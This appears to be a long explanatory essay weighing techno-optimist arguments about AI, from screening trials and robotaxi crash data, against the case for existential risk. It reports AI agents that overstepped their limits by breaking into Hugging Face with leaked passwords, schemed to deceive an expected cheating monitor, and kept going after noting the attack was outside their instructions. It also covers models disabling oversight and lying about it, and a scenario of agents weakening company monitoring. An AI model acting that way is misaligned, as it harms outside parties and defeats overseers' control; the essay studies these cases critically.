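Dario Amodei of Anthropic has more specific hopes for AI than even Andreessen does, but he rejects Andreessen's conclusion. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) predicted that powerful AI could compress a century of scientific and social progress into five to ten years. He had in mind millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, each able to work alone for days or weeks. He listed proving unsolved mathematical theorems among the model's abilities, and by late 2026 AI systems had proved several that had been open for decades.

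Andreessen claims that society has faced a six-decade demoralisation campaign under names that include "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". He therefore treats people who fear extinction and people who audit hiring software as parts of one movement. Other optimists dismiss only the extinction fears, which they consider a distraction. Amodei thinks market forces will deliver most of AI's benefits anyway, but people's choices can greatly change the risks, so he and his company talk mostly about risks.

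This gives him a reason to accept some delay. If the benefits will come anyway, waiting a year means losing one year of them, while a catastrophe could mean losing them all. Andreessen could reply that even a year matters greatly, since about 60 million people die annually and a technology that cured most diseases would save many of them. Who is right depends on how likely a catastrophe is and whether a delay would make it less likely.

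Both men have a financial interest in AI's success, and Andreessen's firm still promotes the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 the firm reposted a 2023 discussion between Horowitz and Andreessen, whose topics included how technology can support marginalised communities.

### Past gains and who received them

The claim about past technology is the best supported part of the argument. Around 1800, more than four in ten of the world's children died before the age of five, and now fewer than one in 25 do. Vaccines, clean water, antibiotics and fertiliser account for much of the decline. Cities also had to raise taxes for sewers and governments had to organise vaccination, but they could have done little without the technology.

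Andreessen also claims that nearly everyone shares in the gains. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep about 2% of the value their technology creates, and concludes that the other 98% goes to society. Nordhaus's figure is an average for American business in the second half of the twentieth century. It doesn't show how the remainder was divided among consumers, and it doesn't subtract harm to third parties, such as people who breathe a factory's smoke.

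In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that ordinary people have benefited from new technology only when they had enough power to claim a share. Their main example is the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Many people also came to work longer hours, in crowded and filthy towns. Wages grew much faster later in the nineteenth century, when workers were forming unions and winning the vote. Acemoglu and Johnson also credit newer technologies such as railways, which created work for people as well as replacing it.

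Andreessen asserts that technology drives wages up and cites 300 years of history as proof. The full 300 years do support him, but someone who entered a cotton mill in 1790 could have spent an entire working life there before wages rose. It is less certain that politics caused the eventual rise. Allen attributes the delay mainly to an economic cause, the large amount of capital needed to build factories, which led profits to take a growing share of income until the mid-nineteenth century. If he is right, wages might have risen without the unions, though perhaps later or by less.

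Even a large and widely shared gain does not by itself help the people a technology injures. Economists often count a change as an improvement if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. By that standard, face recognition might be an improvement because it has helped find missing children, even though Kimberlee Williams lost six months and a job because of a false match.

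### Faster science and better screening

Amodei's case that AI will have larger effects than earlier technologies relies heavily on biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often several each, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. He concludes that a much larger number of talented researchers, human or artificial, could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

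This argument looks stronger in hindsight than it is, because in 1990 nobody knew which of the many oddities in bacterial DNA would turn out to be useful. Successful scientists may also succeed again partly because they get more money and better students. Amodei concedes that cells grow at their own pace and that trials in people can take years. But AI has already made a major contribution to biology. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

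Some of the best evidence of a benefit to patients comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in breast screening. It enrolled 105,934 Swedish women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other group, software rated the risk in each mammogram to decide whether one or two radiologists would read it, and helped them spot suspicious areas. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that radiologists working with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and had 44% less reading to do.

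*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds and include those that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes this as a 12% reduction and quotes a radiologist who considers it clinically relevant. But the result is compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so it could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed only to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did so.

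The extra cancers found are harder to interpret. AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2. Some of the remaining 1.2 may be tumours that would have become dangerous later, and finding them early could save lives. Others may be harmless, and so cases of overdiagnosis. Gommers and colleagues report that sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Finding a harmless tumour also raises sensitivity, so the increase doesn't show how many of the extra cancers would have become dangerous.

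*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the extra cancers point to a real benefit, because most were invasive but small and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but as Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis. It also recorded no data on race or ethnicity, so it can't show whether the software works equally well across racial and ethnic groups. Still, the trial usefully established that radiologists using the software did far less reading and found more cancers, with no increase in false alarms.

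Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, doubt that when AI saves doctors time, they will get to spend it with their patients. Demand for health care is nearly unlimited, and managers can count patients treated far more easily than they can measure care, so they have good reason to book more appointments. More appointments would benefit people on waiting lists, so the argument counts against the promise that AI will make medicine more humane, but not against the promise that more people will get treatment.

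In the model behind *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, AI reading alone missed fewer cancers than two radiologists did (85 compared with 144), but it raised 4,097 false alarms, many more than the radiologists, and cost more. Keeping the doctor doesn't guarantee the best result either. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now very old, but the doctors' problem was making use of good advice, which a more accurate model won't necessarily solve.

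### What a delay costs

Driverless cars are the clearest example of harm from delay, because people go on driving until the cars are approved. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars were involved in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. It puts the reduction at 95% for crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

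This company study compares Waymo's cars with human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. The human drivers include drunk drivers, so the figures don't show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober and attentive person. Waymo also raises the human figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

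An outside study supports the main result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to the police. The gap for reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo did slightly worse than people. IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, and the institute's president said the current crash-data system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

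In a 2026 update, Waymo estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days. At that rate, taking its cars off the road for a year would lead to about 45 more such crashes. The company also cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which introducing self-driving cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

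This reasoning requires some way of knowing, before a car goes into service, that it is safer than human drivers. Waymo started work in 2009 and did not open a driverless service to the public until 2020. Its rival Cruise expanded quickly. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permit, and its owner, General Motors, abandoned the robotaxi business a year later. IIHS could not calculate Cruise's crash rate, because only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage. Waymo's record is therefore evidence about a careful company, and MASAI is evidence about software tested in a randomised trial. Both support using AI that has passed long and demanding tests, but they give little support for shortening those tests.

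Other technologies show that delay can cause deaths or prevent them. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) estimated that Germany's retreat from nuclear power caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants replaced the lost power and polluted the air. Andreessen would cite this as vindication. But in 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US drug regulator, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children elsewhere, but few in the United States.

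The income lost by delaying AI also varies with the system. Humlum and Vestergaard found almost no effect of chatbots on pay in Danish register data, so withholding those tools for a year would have cost the average worker little. More capable systems could change that, but Andreessen treats the loss as certain for every kind of AI.

### Who corrects the harms

Developers sometimes fix faults quickly. Microsoft greatly reduced its facial analysis software's errors on darker-skinned women after *Gender Shades* reported them, and OpenAI took only days to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. Emil Michael of the Pentagon was counting on such corrections when he suggested leaving the market to deal with AI's harms.

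Markets correct a product when dissatisfied customers stop buying it, but many people harmed by AI were never customers. Kimberlee Williams did not buy a face-search product. Dutch parents could not choose another tax authority to handle their childcare allowance, and patients with sepsis don't choose the hospital's warning software. In each case the buyer was an organisation that could stay satisfied for years while other people suffered from the errors.

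Outsiders often have to find a fault before developers correct it. Independent researchers, for example, exposed the bias in the hospital software that scored patients by cost. Much of this work could fairly be called "tech ethics", which Andreessen lists among his enemies. He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but if fewer people did this work, developers would discover fewer harms and take longer to correct them.

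### The optimists' reply to their critics

Techno-optimists can fairly complain that critics tend to record AI's mistakes but not people's. In July 2026 the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents US state road-safety offices, said that the country had long expected driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting a human driving record" that kills tens of thousands of people (GHSA, *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*).

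The complaint applies well beyond cars. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to more than half of the American convictions that DNA evidence has since overturned. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year in the United States. Someone who rejects a diagnostic tool because it is sometimes wrong has to consider how often doctors are wrong without it.

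But comparing AI's errors with human errors makes sense only when AI replaces the human. A Waymo car replaces a driver, whereas police use face recognition alongside eyewitnesses. A false match can make a witness's mistake more likely, as several of the wrongful arrests showed, so the error rate of eyewitnesses doesn't justify using the software.

Andreessen answers the charge of alienation more directly. He accepts that machines take choices away from people, but thinks material abundance more than makes up for this by giving them freedom to create their own lives. Shorter hours and higher pay would certainly improve many lives. But someone who spends 40 hours a week following a scanner's instructions would get these benefits outside work, without regaining the choices lost at work. A worker with children to feed might still accept that exchange, though Marx would not have.

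Optimists also argue that precaution hurts the poor most, since the rich already have good doctors and lawyers. Some medical evidence supports this. Sánchez reports a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which software, with no specialist present, detected 87.2% of cases of diabetic eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without it. In a district with no eye doctor, that could save many people's sight. But poor people are also more likely to have AI imposed on them by an authority or employer, as the Dutch parents and the Nairobi labellers did. Precaution would therefore hurt them if it blocked the eye test but help them if it blocked the Dutch risk model.

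### Counting both kinds of error

Waymo's data make it possible to compare the harm its cars are involved in with the harm they prevent. The table shows how many injury crashes Waymo's cars had over 271.3 million miles and how many human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance.

| Type of crash with an injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
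| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian hit | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclist hit | 65 | 9 |
| All types, including others | about 1,020 | about 180 |

Waymo did not cause all 180 crashes. Nearly half were rear-end collisions, and *Rise of the machines*, the full IIHS study, reports that Waymo's cars run into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers do but get hit from behind only 40% less often. Even if Waymo had caused all 180, and none of the people hurt would have been hurt otherwise, its cars would still have prevented more than five injury crashes for each one they caused.

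That is a strong result, but the 180 crashes and the 1,020 involve mostly different people. A cyclist injured by a Waymo car can sue the company, but gains nothing from the crashes that other cyclists avoided. The count also has no separate figure for deaths, because Waymo has not driven enough miles for a reliable one.

It also omits danger that has not yet led to a crash. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California took Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways in November 2026. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. Because the cars share software, a single fault can affect the whole fleet at once, unlike one driver's bad habits.

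A table of crashes also omits harms that critical scholars study, such as taxi drivers losing their jobs and people being filmed by the cars' cameras. Police have already obtained footage from these cameras. The table compares Waymo only with today's human drivers, not with better buses or lower speed limits. Waymo replies that a city can have its cars as well as both of these, particularly since private investors pay for the cars.

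The count is still useful, and critics would have a stronger case against police face searches or insurers' algorithms if the organisations using them had to publish one. But counting works for road accidents because they are frequent enough to measure and survivors can change the cars, and it could not work for a disaster that happened once and left nobody to correct the mistake. For this reason, Amodei can share most of Andreessen's hopes and still want to slow down.

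## The existential-risk case

People who want to prevent human extinction have to act before there is any record of the harm, so they rely mostly on arguments about how AI will develop and on rough probability estimates. Since July 2026 they can also point to a serious incident.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave existential risk its usual definition in a 2002 essay. The definition covers anything that would either destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A worldwide tyranny that could never end would qualify under the second part, even if nobody died. That part requires a view of what humanity's potential is, which critics distrust. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the term mainly for extinction, since that is what the debate about AI is mostly about.

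AI could lead to extinction by two main routes. The first is misuse or accident, above all with biological or chemical weapons. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed that a system for designing medicines could easily be made to propose thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known. Turning a design into a weapon would still take much more work, and killing everyone would be far harder than killing many people. Even so, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

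The second route is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. This route needs no terrorist, only a system that pursues the wrong goal and that people can't stop. (Some researchers also describe a slower route, in which smaller social harms build up until institutions fail.)

### The argument for loss of control

Most later writers have followed the version of the argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014):

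1. Companies will build AI systems that pursue goals, and some of these will become much more capable than people.
2. Developers can't reliably make such a system pursue the goals they intend.
3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running, keeps the same goal and acquires resources.
4. People can't correct or stop a system that greatly outmatches them.
5. So people could lose control for good, and might all die, without anyone having wanted it.

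The argument doesn't require a conscious machine. A "goal" here is whatever result a system's behaviour reliably steers towards.

In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) objects to the first premise, arguing that Bostrom takes superintelligence for granted and never explains how it would emerge. This criticism was fairer in 2014 than it is now, because AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

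The usual illustration of the second premise is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found he couldn't eat. Today's developers have a different difficulty, because they train models on examples and feedback and never write the goal down. Bengio and colleagues describe two experiments in which this went wrong. In one, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people their answers were right, but no better at giving right answers. In the other, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

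Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about values such as not killing people. Language models have made her view more plausible in one respect, because they can explain what was wrong with King Midas's wish that everything he touched turn to gold. Bostrom, by contrast, argues that a system can have almost any combination of intelligence and goals. A con artist, for example, understands his victim's wishes without sharing them. Researchers have to observe AI systems to find out whether training makes them act on the values they can describe.

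The third premise, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, is that power is useful as a means to nearly any purpose. A machine built only to make paperclips would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because being off would mean fewer paperclips. Grba replies that software designed for one goal has no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose, but the premise concerns power only as a means. A better objection is that most tasks are limited. A system that has to book a flight gains nothing from owning a power station, and developers can train it to stop when told. The premise is therefore much more convincing for systems that pursue a result relentlessly, which customers do pay for, than for AI in general.

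Critics of the fourth premise argue that people would have many chances to intervene. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't turn off the computers once they noticed an AI trying to wipe them out. Blake Richards and colleagues (2023) argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, so it would have a reason to keep them alive until machines ran the whole economy. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could make money in financial markets and persuade people to help it. They infer these abilities largely from the definition of superintelligence, which makes their answer hard to refute or test.

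The safest time to intervene is before a dangerous system is built. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks fears of an AI catastrophe are overblown, wrote that the way to deal with an all-powerful doomsday computer is simply not to build one, and some of the people most afraid of AI want the same thing.

### The strongest version and the official assessment

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further than Bostrom. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that every human being will die if a superintelligence is built with methods like today's. Training, they say, gives a system goals that nobody chose. They compare it to evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners and use contraception. In pursuing goals just as remote from what its makers had rewarded, a superintelligence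 would use up the resources people need. Engineers normally learn from failures, but they argue that the first serious failure here would leave nobody alive to learn from it. They call for an international treaty to halt the work.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) says Yudkowsky and Soares's book presents the classic chain of reasoning as a certainty. That confidence is hard to justify. Someone who thought each of the four premises 80% likely, given the ones before it, would put the conclusion at 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that many different paths lead to the same outcome, so the conclusion can hold even if one premise fails. In any case, 41% would be more than enough reason to support the treaty they propose.

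Bengio and colleagues are much more cautious. More than 100 experts worked on their report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues say that loss of control would require AI systems with the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use it that way, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that AI systems did "not pose immediate loss of control risks". Models had disabled simulated oversight in laboratories and lied about it, but agents still lost track of long tasks and couldn't reliably copy themselves to new computers. They didn't expect these limits to be permanent, because the length of task that agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

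### The missing precursors and the July break-in

El Louadi's main objection is the lack of evidence. He wrote in November 2025 that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or misalignment that resisted correction, sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to improve itself would set off an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that people should become more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe.

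For most of those sixty years no machine could have shown any of these things, so their absence is weak evidence. His chart of annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, is also misleading. It shows gains falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose nearly fivefold. Scores can't exceed 100%, and leading models were already close to 90%, so the gains had to shrink. His point about self-improvement has held up better. Amodei says AI now does much of the work of building its successors, but people still direct that work and pay for it.

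His claim about autonomous strategy held for less than eight months, until a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

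OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. An estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness didn't allow this. OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found traces of other agents on a shared server that supplied software. On 8 July one of them began leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents eventually used the server as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

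Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct answer to any task. But they had inferred from a research paper that a program would read their records and disqualify any agent that had cheated. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive the program they expected to check them. Some thought Hugging Face might hold information about it. After finding working login details on the internet, they broke in on 11 July, and about 700 agents joined the attack. By the next morning they had reached private database records and code. Many then stopped running, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

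This counts against Mitchell's view. The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their instructions, and then carried on. One explained, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts occasionally had an effect. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

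The evidence on instrumental convergence is mixed. The agents collected passwords, internet access and administrator rights, much as Bostrom would have predicted. They were less attached to their own survival. Several volunteered for experiments that would probably end their runs, to get information for the others. But some of these had already concluded that they had little chance of passing, so they may have valued survival only as a means to a score, which is all that Bostrom's argument requires.

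People did notice that something was wrong, as Schmidt had expected. On 4 July, before the main episode, agents caused an outage on the same shared server. OpenAI paused some of its tests, fixed a security hole and wiped the server, which also erased an earlier message board. It then restarted the tests, and the agents had a new board within about a day. But cutting off access worked when Hugging Face did it, and some agents whose logins had stopped working simply waited.

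Another weakness in oversight was that the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, because they had far more material than they could read in six days. They caught the model making mistakes and couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

None of this shows that AI systems want power for its own sake or would kill to get it. OpenAI had told the agents to hack something and had turned off filters that would probably have blocked many of their actions. About 7% of the records contained faked entries, but the ones the investigators found were small tests of a method for fooling the scoring program. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The investigation didn't cover how training had produced this behaviour, or whether the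 agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Cotra draws a more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then bring newer models into it and weaken the company's monitoring, until they controlled the development of later systems. Her percentage is an impression, since nobody knows how much it would take to reach a takeover, and each later stage of her scenario requires abilities that the July agents didn't show.

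A reader of her post suggested that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description, because the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete a task. That is probably right, but it is not very reassuring, because Bostrom's paperclip machine is dangerous for the same reason.

### How small a chance can people ignore?

Someone who finds this argument unconvincing may still think there is a small chance that it is right. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the larger a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow the same reasoning when they test many patients with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because missing one heart attack is much worse than running an unnecessary test. Price concludes that people who want to dismiss the risk of extinction need far more certainty than people who want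 to investigate it.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the real figure was about one in 100. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The engineers' rough guess was much closer to the actual rate than the managers' target, even though it was not based on a large trial. But the engineers were judging a machine they had built and flown, and nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

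The arithmetic behind Price's principle is simple. If there is a 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people, the expected loss is

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 lives,

roughly as many as died in the Second World War. No actual outcome involves 80 million deaths, since either everyone dies or nobody does. The figure is an average that allows people to compare a small chance of a huge loss with a near-certain smaller one.

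An expected-value calculation is only as reliable as the probability it uses. The expected loss would be 400 million lives at a probability of 5%, but 8,000 at one in a million, which is fewer than die on the world's roads in three days. Grba, drawing on critics within the field, objects that expected value is hard to apply rigorously with so little information about the probabilities. Price replies that governments often have to use contested estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. He is right about that, but a government acting on a poor estimate should at least check whether its decision would change if the estimate were ten times too high.

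The expected loss is also not enough to decide how to respond to the risk. Suppose that a year's delay in AI development would cut the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9%, saving eight million lives in expectation. Suppose also, as Andreessen might argue, that the delay would postpone treatments that would have saved a tenth of the 60 million people who die each year. Six million lives would then be lost, and the delay would still save more than that. If it cut the risk by only half as much, it would save four million, and Andreessen would be right. The decision would depend on a difference of 0.05 percentage points, and no one can measure the effect of a delay anywhere near that precisely.

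A further problem is what philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and says that he will otherwise use magical powers to kill a trillion people. You think there is a one in a billion chance that he is telling the truth. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, so you should apparently hand over the wallet. If you hesitate, he can threaten more people. A rule that lets anyone win an argument by naming a bigger disaster is flawed, though philosophers disagree about where the flaw is.

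Price answers that the estimates for AI are far from tiny. That answer works at 1%, since people buy insurance against much smaller risks. The calculation with eight billion people doesn't depend on future generations, but the answer works less well for arguments that count everyone who might ever live. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom assumed that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. On that assumption, reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives, and almost any sacrifice by people alive today begins to look reasonable. Grba mentions another of Bostrom's papers, which considers fitting everyone with a "freedom tag" of cameras and microphones so that the authorities could stop anyone developing a catastrophic weapon. Bostrom was exploring what safety might require in a very dangerous world, but the example shows how easily large enough numbers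 can outweigh objections to total surveillance.

### What experts believe

Price recommends relying on experts, but the experts disagree about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, considers it effectively zero. Median estimates also vary widely between groups.

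| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters with a strong record on short-term questions | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 2,778 published AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or something similar from advanced AI | 5%, or 10% on one wording |
| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |

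Participants in the tournament, organised by Ezra Karger and colleagues, had months to persuade one another but barely converged. The forecasters' record supports the lowest figure less than it might seem, because they gave AI only about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. People who underestimate how fast AI will improve may well underestimate its dangers too.

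AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, explains in its *FAQ* that several versions of the question produced similar answers, so the 5% doesn't depend on one particular wording. It may still depend on who replied, as only about 15% of those invited did. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported critics' concerns about the survey and AI Impacts' links to effective altruism. The leaders in the last row had largely built their careers on the problem, so they were unlikely to think the risk was small.

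Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that their views formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch off a misbehaving system. Others saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop its own drives. Overall, 51% expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and 35% thought people could always turn them off.

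In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought those risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are consistent because someone can think the risks are overstated and still want people to work on them.

Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety. About 63% of respondents had never come across instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. Field suggests that better explanations would help, but the worry could easily come before the knowledge, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Only about 10% of those invited answered, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme.

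These figures all summarise opinion. They can't show that the risk is 5% rather than 0.5%, and nobody can check them against past extinctions. But they show that concern about extinction extends well beyond a few eccentrics, which is enough to meet Price's low bar for investigating the risk. They are much too uncertain to settle whether to adopt a policy whose merits depend on tenths of a percentage point.

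### Does it matter where the idea came from?

Some critical scholars think that fear of extinction and dreams of a technological utopia come from the same ideology. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL. They include transhumanism, which hopes to improve human bodies and minds through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that their ideals motivate much of the race to build human-level AI.

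Grba similarly argues that the study of existential risk combines transhumanism and longtermism with the belief that morality means maximising total well-being. He also argues that its leading figures are mostly white men from wealthy countries, backed by technology entrepreneurs. Bostrom is an awkward figure for the field's defenders because in 2023 he had to apologise for a racist email he wrote in 1996.

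The connections are real, but they don't show that the fear is mistaken. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who developed much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, but researchers now use their methods to demonstrate racial bias in software. Worry about losing control of machines is also older than most of these movements. Bengio and colleagues point out that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of computing, both expressed it.

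The origins of a claim matter more when people are asked to take it on trust. A reader can check Bostrom's premises but not a colleague's feeling that the risk is 25%, so it's reasonable to ask who the colleague's friends are and who pays him. Origins also matter for the second half of Bostrom's definition. In later work he counted it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survived but never reached "technological maturity". That might include a peaceful world that had decided to stop inventing things, which only someone who shares much of his philosophy would put in the same category as everyone's death.

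### Human failings

Other critics accept that AI could be dangerous but think the problem is people rather than the machine. The roboticist Noel Sharkey has blamed "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this view as the argument from human frailty. According to this argument, AI can threaten humanity only because people are careless, greedy or malicious, or regulate badly. Society already has good reasons to deal with those failings, and doing so would also reduce the danger from AI. Nobody, on this view, needs to devote many resources to scenarios about superintelligence.

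Much about the July break-in supports this argument. OpenAI failed to isolate its agents, gave many of them impossible tasks and restarted the tests days after the first signs of trouble. Somebody had also left working passwords on the internet. A regulator that punished such carelessness might have prevented the attack without any theory of machine goals.

Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, reply that danger can arise even when no individual has failed. For example, several research groups might each publish a harmless result, and the results might be dangerous only in combination. A defender could count failing to foresee the combination as a human failing too, but then every technological disaster would come from human failings, and the argument would no longer be useful for preventing one.

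They also question whether tackling human failings would make the scenarios unnecessary. People need to know what AI systems might do before they can tell which mistakes matter. Engineers who have considered that agents might cooperate against a test would check a shared server first, but they would have no particular reason to worry about it if they assumed that each agent would work alone on its own task. Cotra had studied AI risk for years, but she began the investigation assuming that a few agents had escaped separately.

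The argument from human frailty is stronger on responsibility. Whatever caused the agents' behaviour, OpenAI chose to build, run and restart them, and a court can hold a company liable without deciding whether its software had goals of its own.

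## The argument that extinction talk distracts from present harm

Many critical scholars want public debate about AI to concentrate on what companies have already done. Their argument that talk of extinction draws attention, money or regulation away from documented harms has become known as the distraction argument. Whether such talk distracts is a separate question from whether the danger is real. An imaginary danger might distract nobody, while a hospital that spends its whole budget preparing for the next pandemic can neglect its cancer patients even though pandemics happen.

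### The critics of 2023

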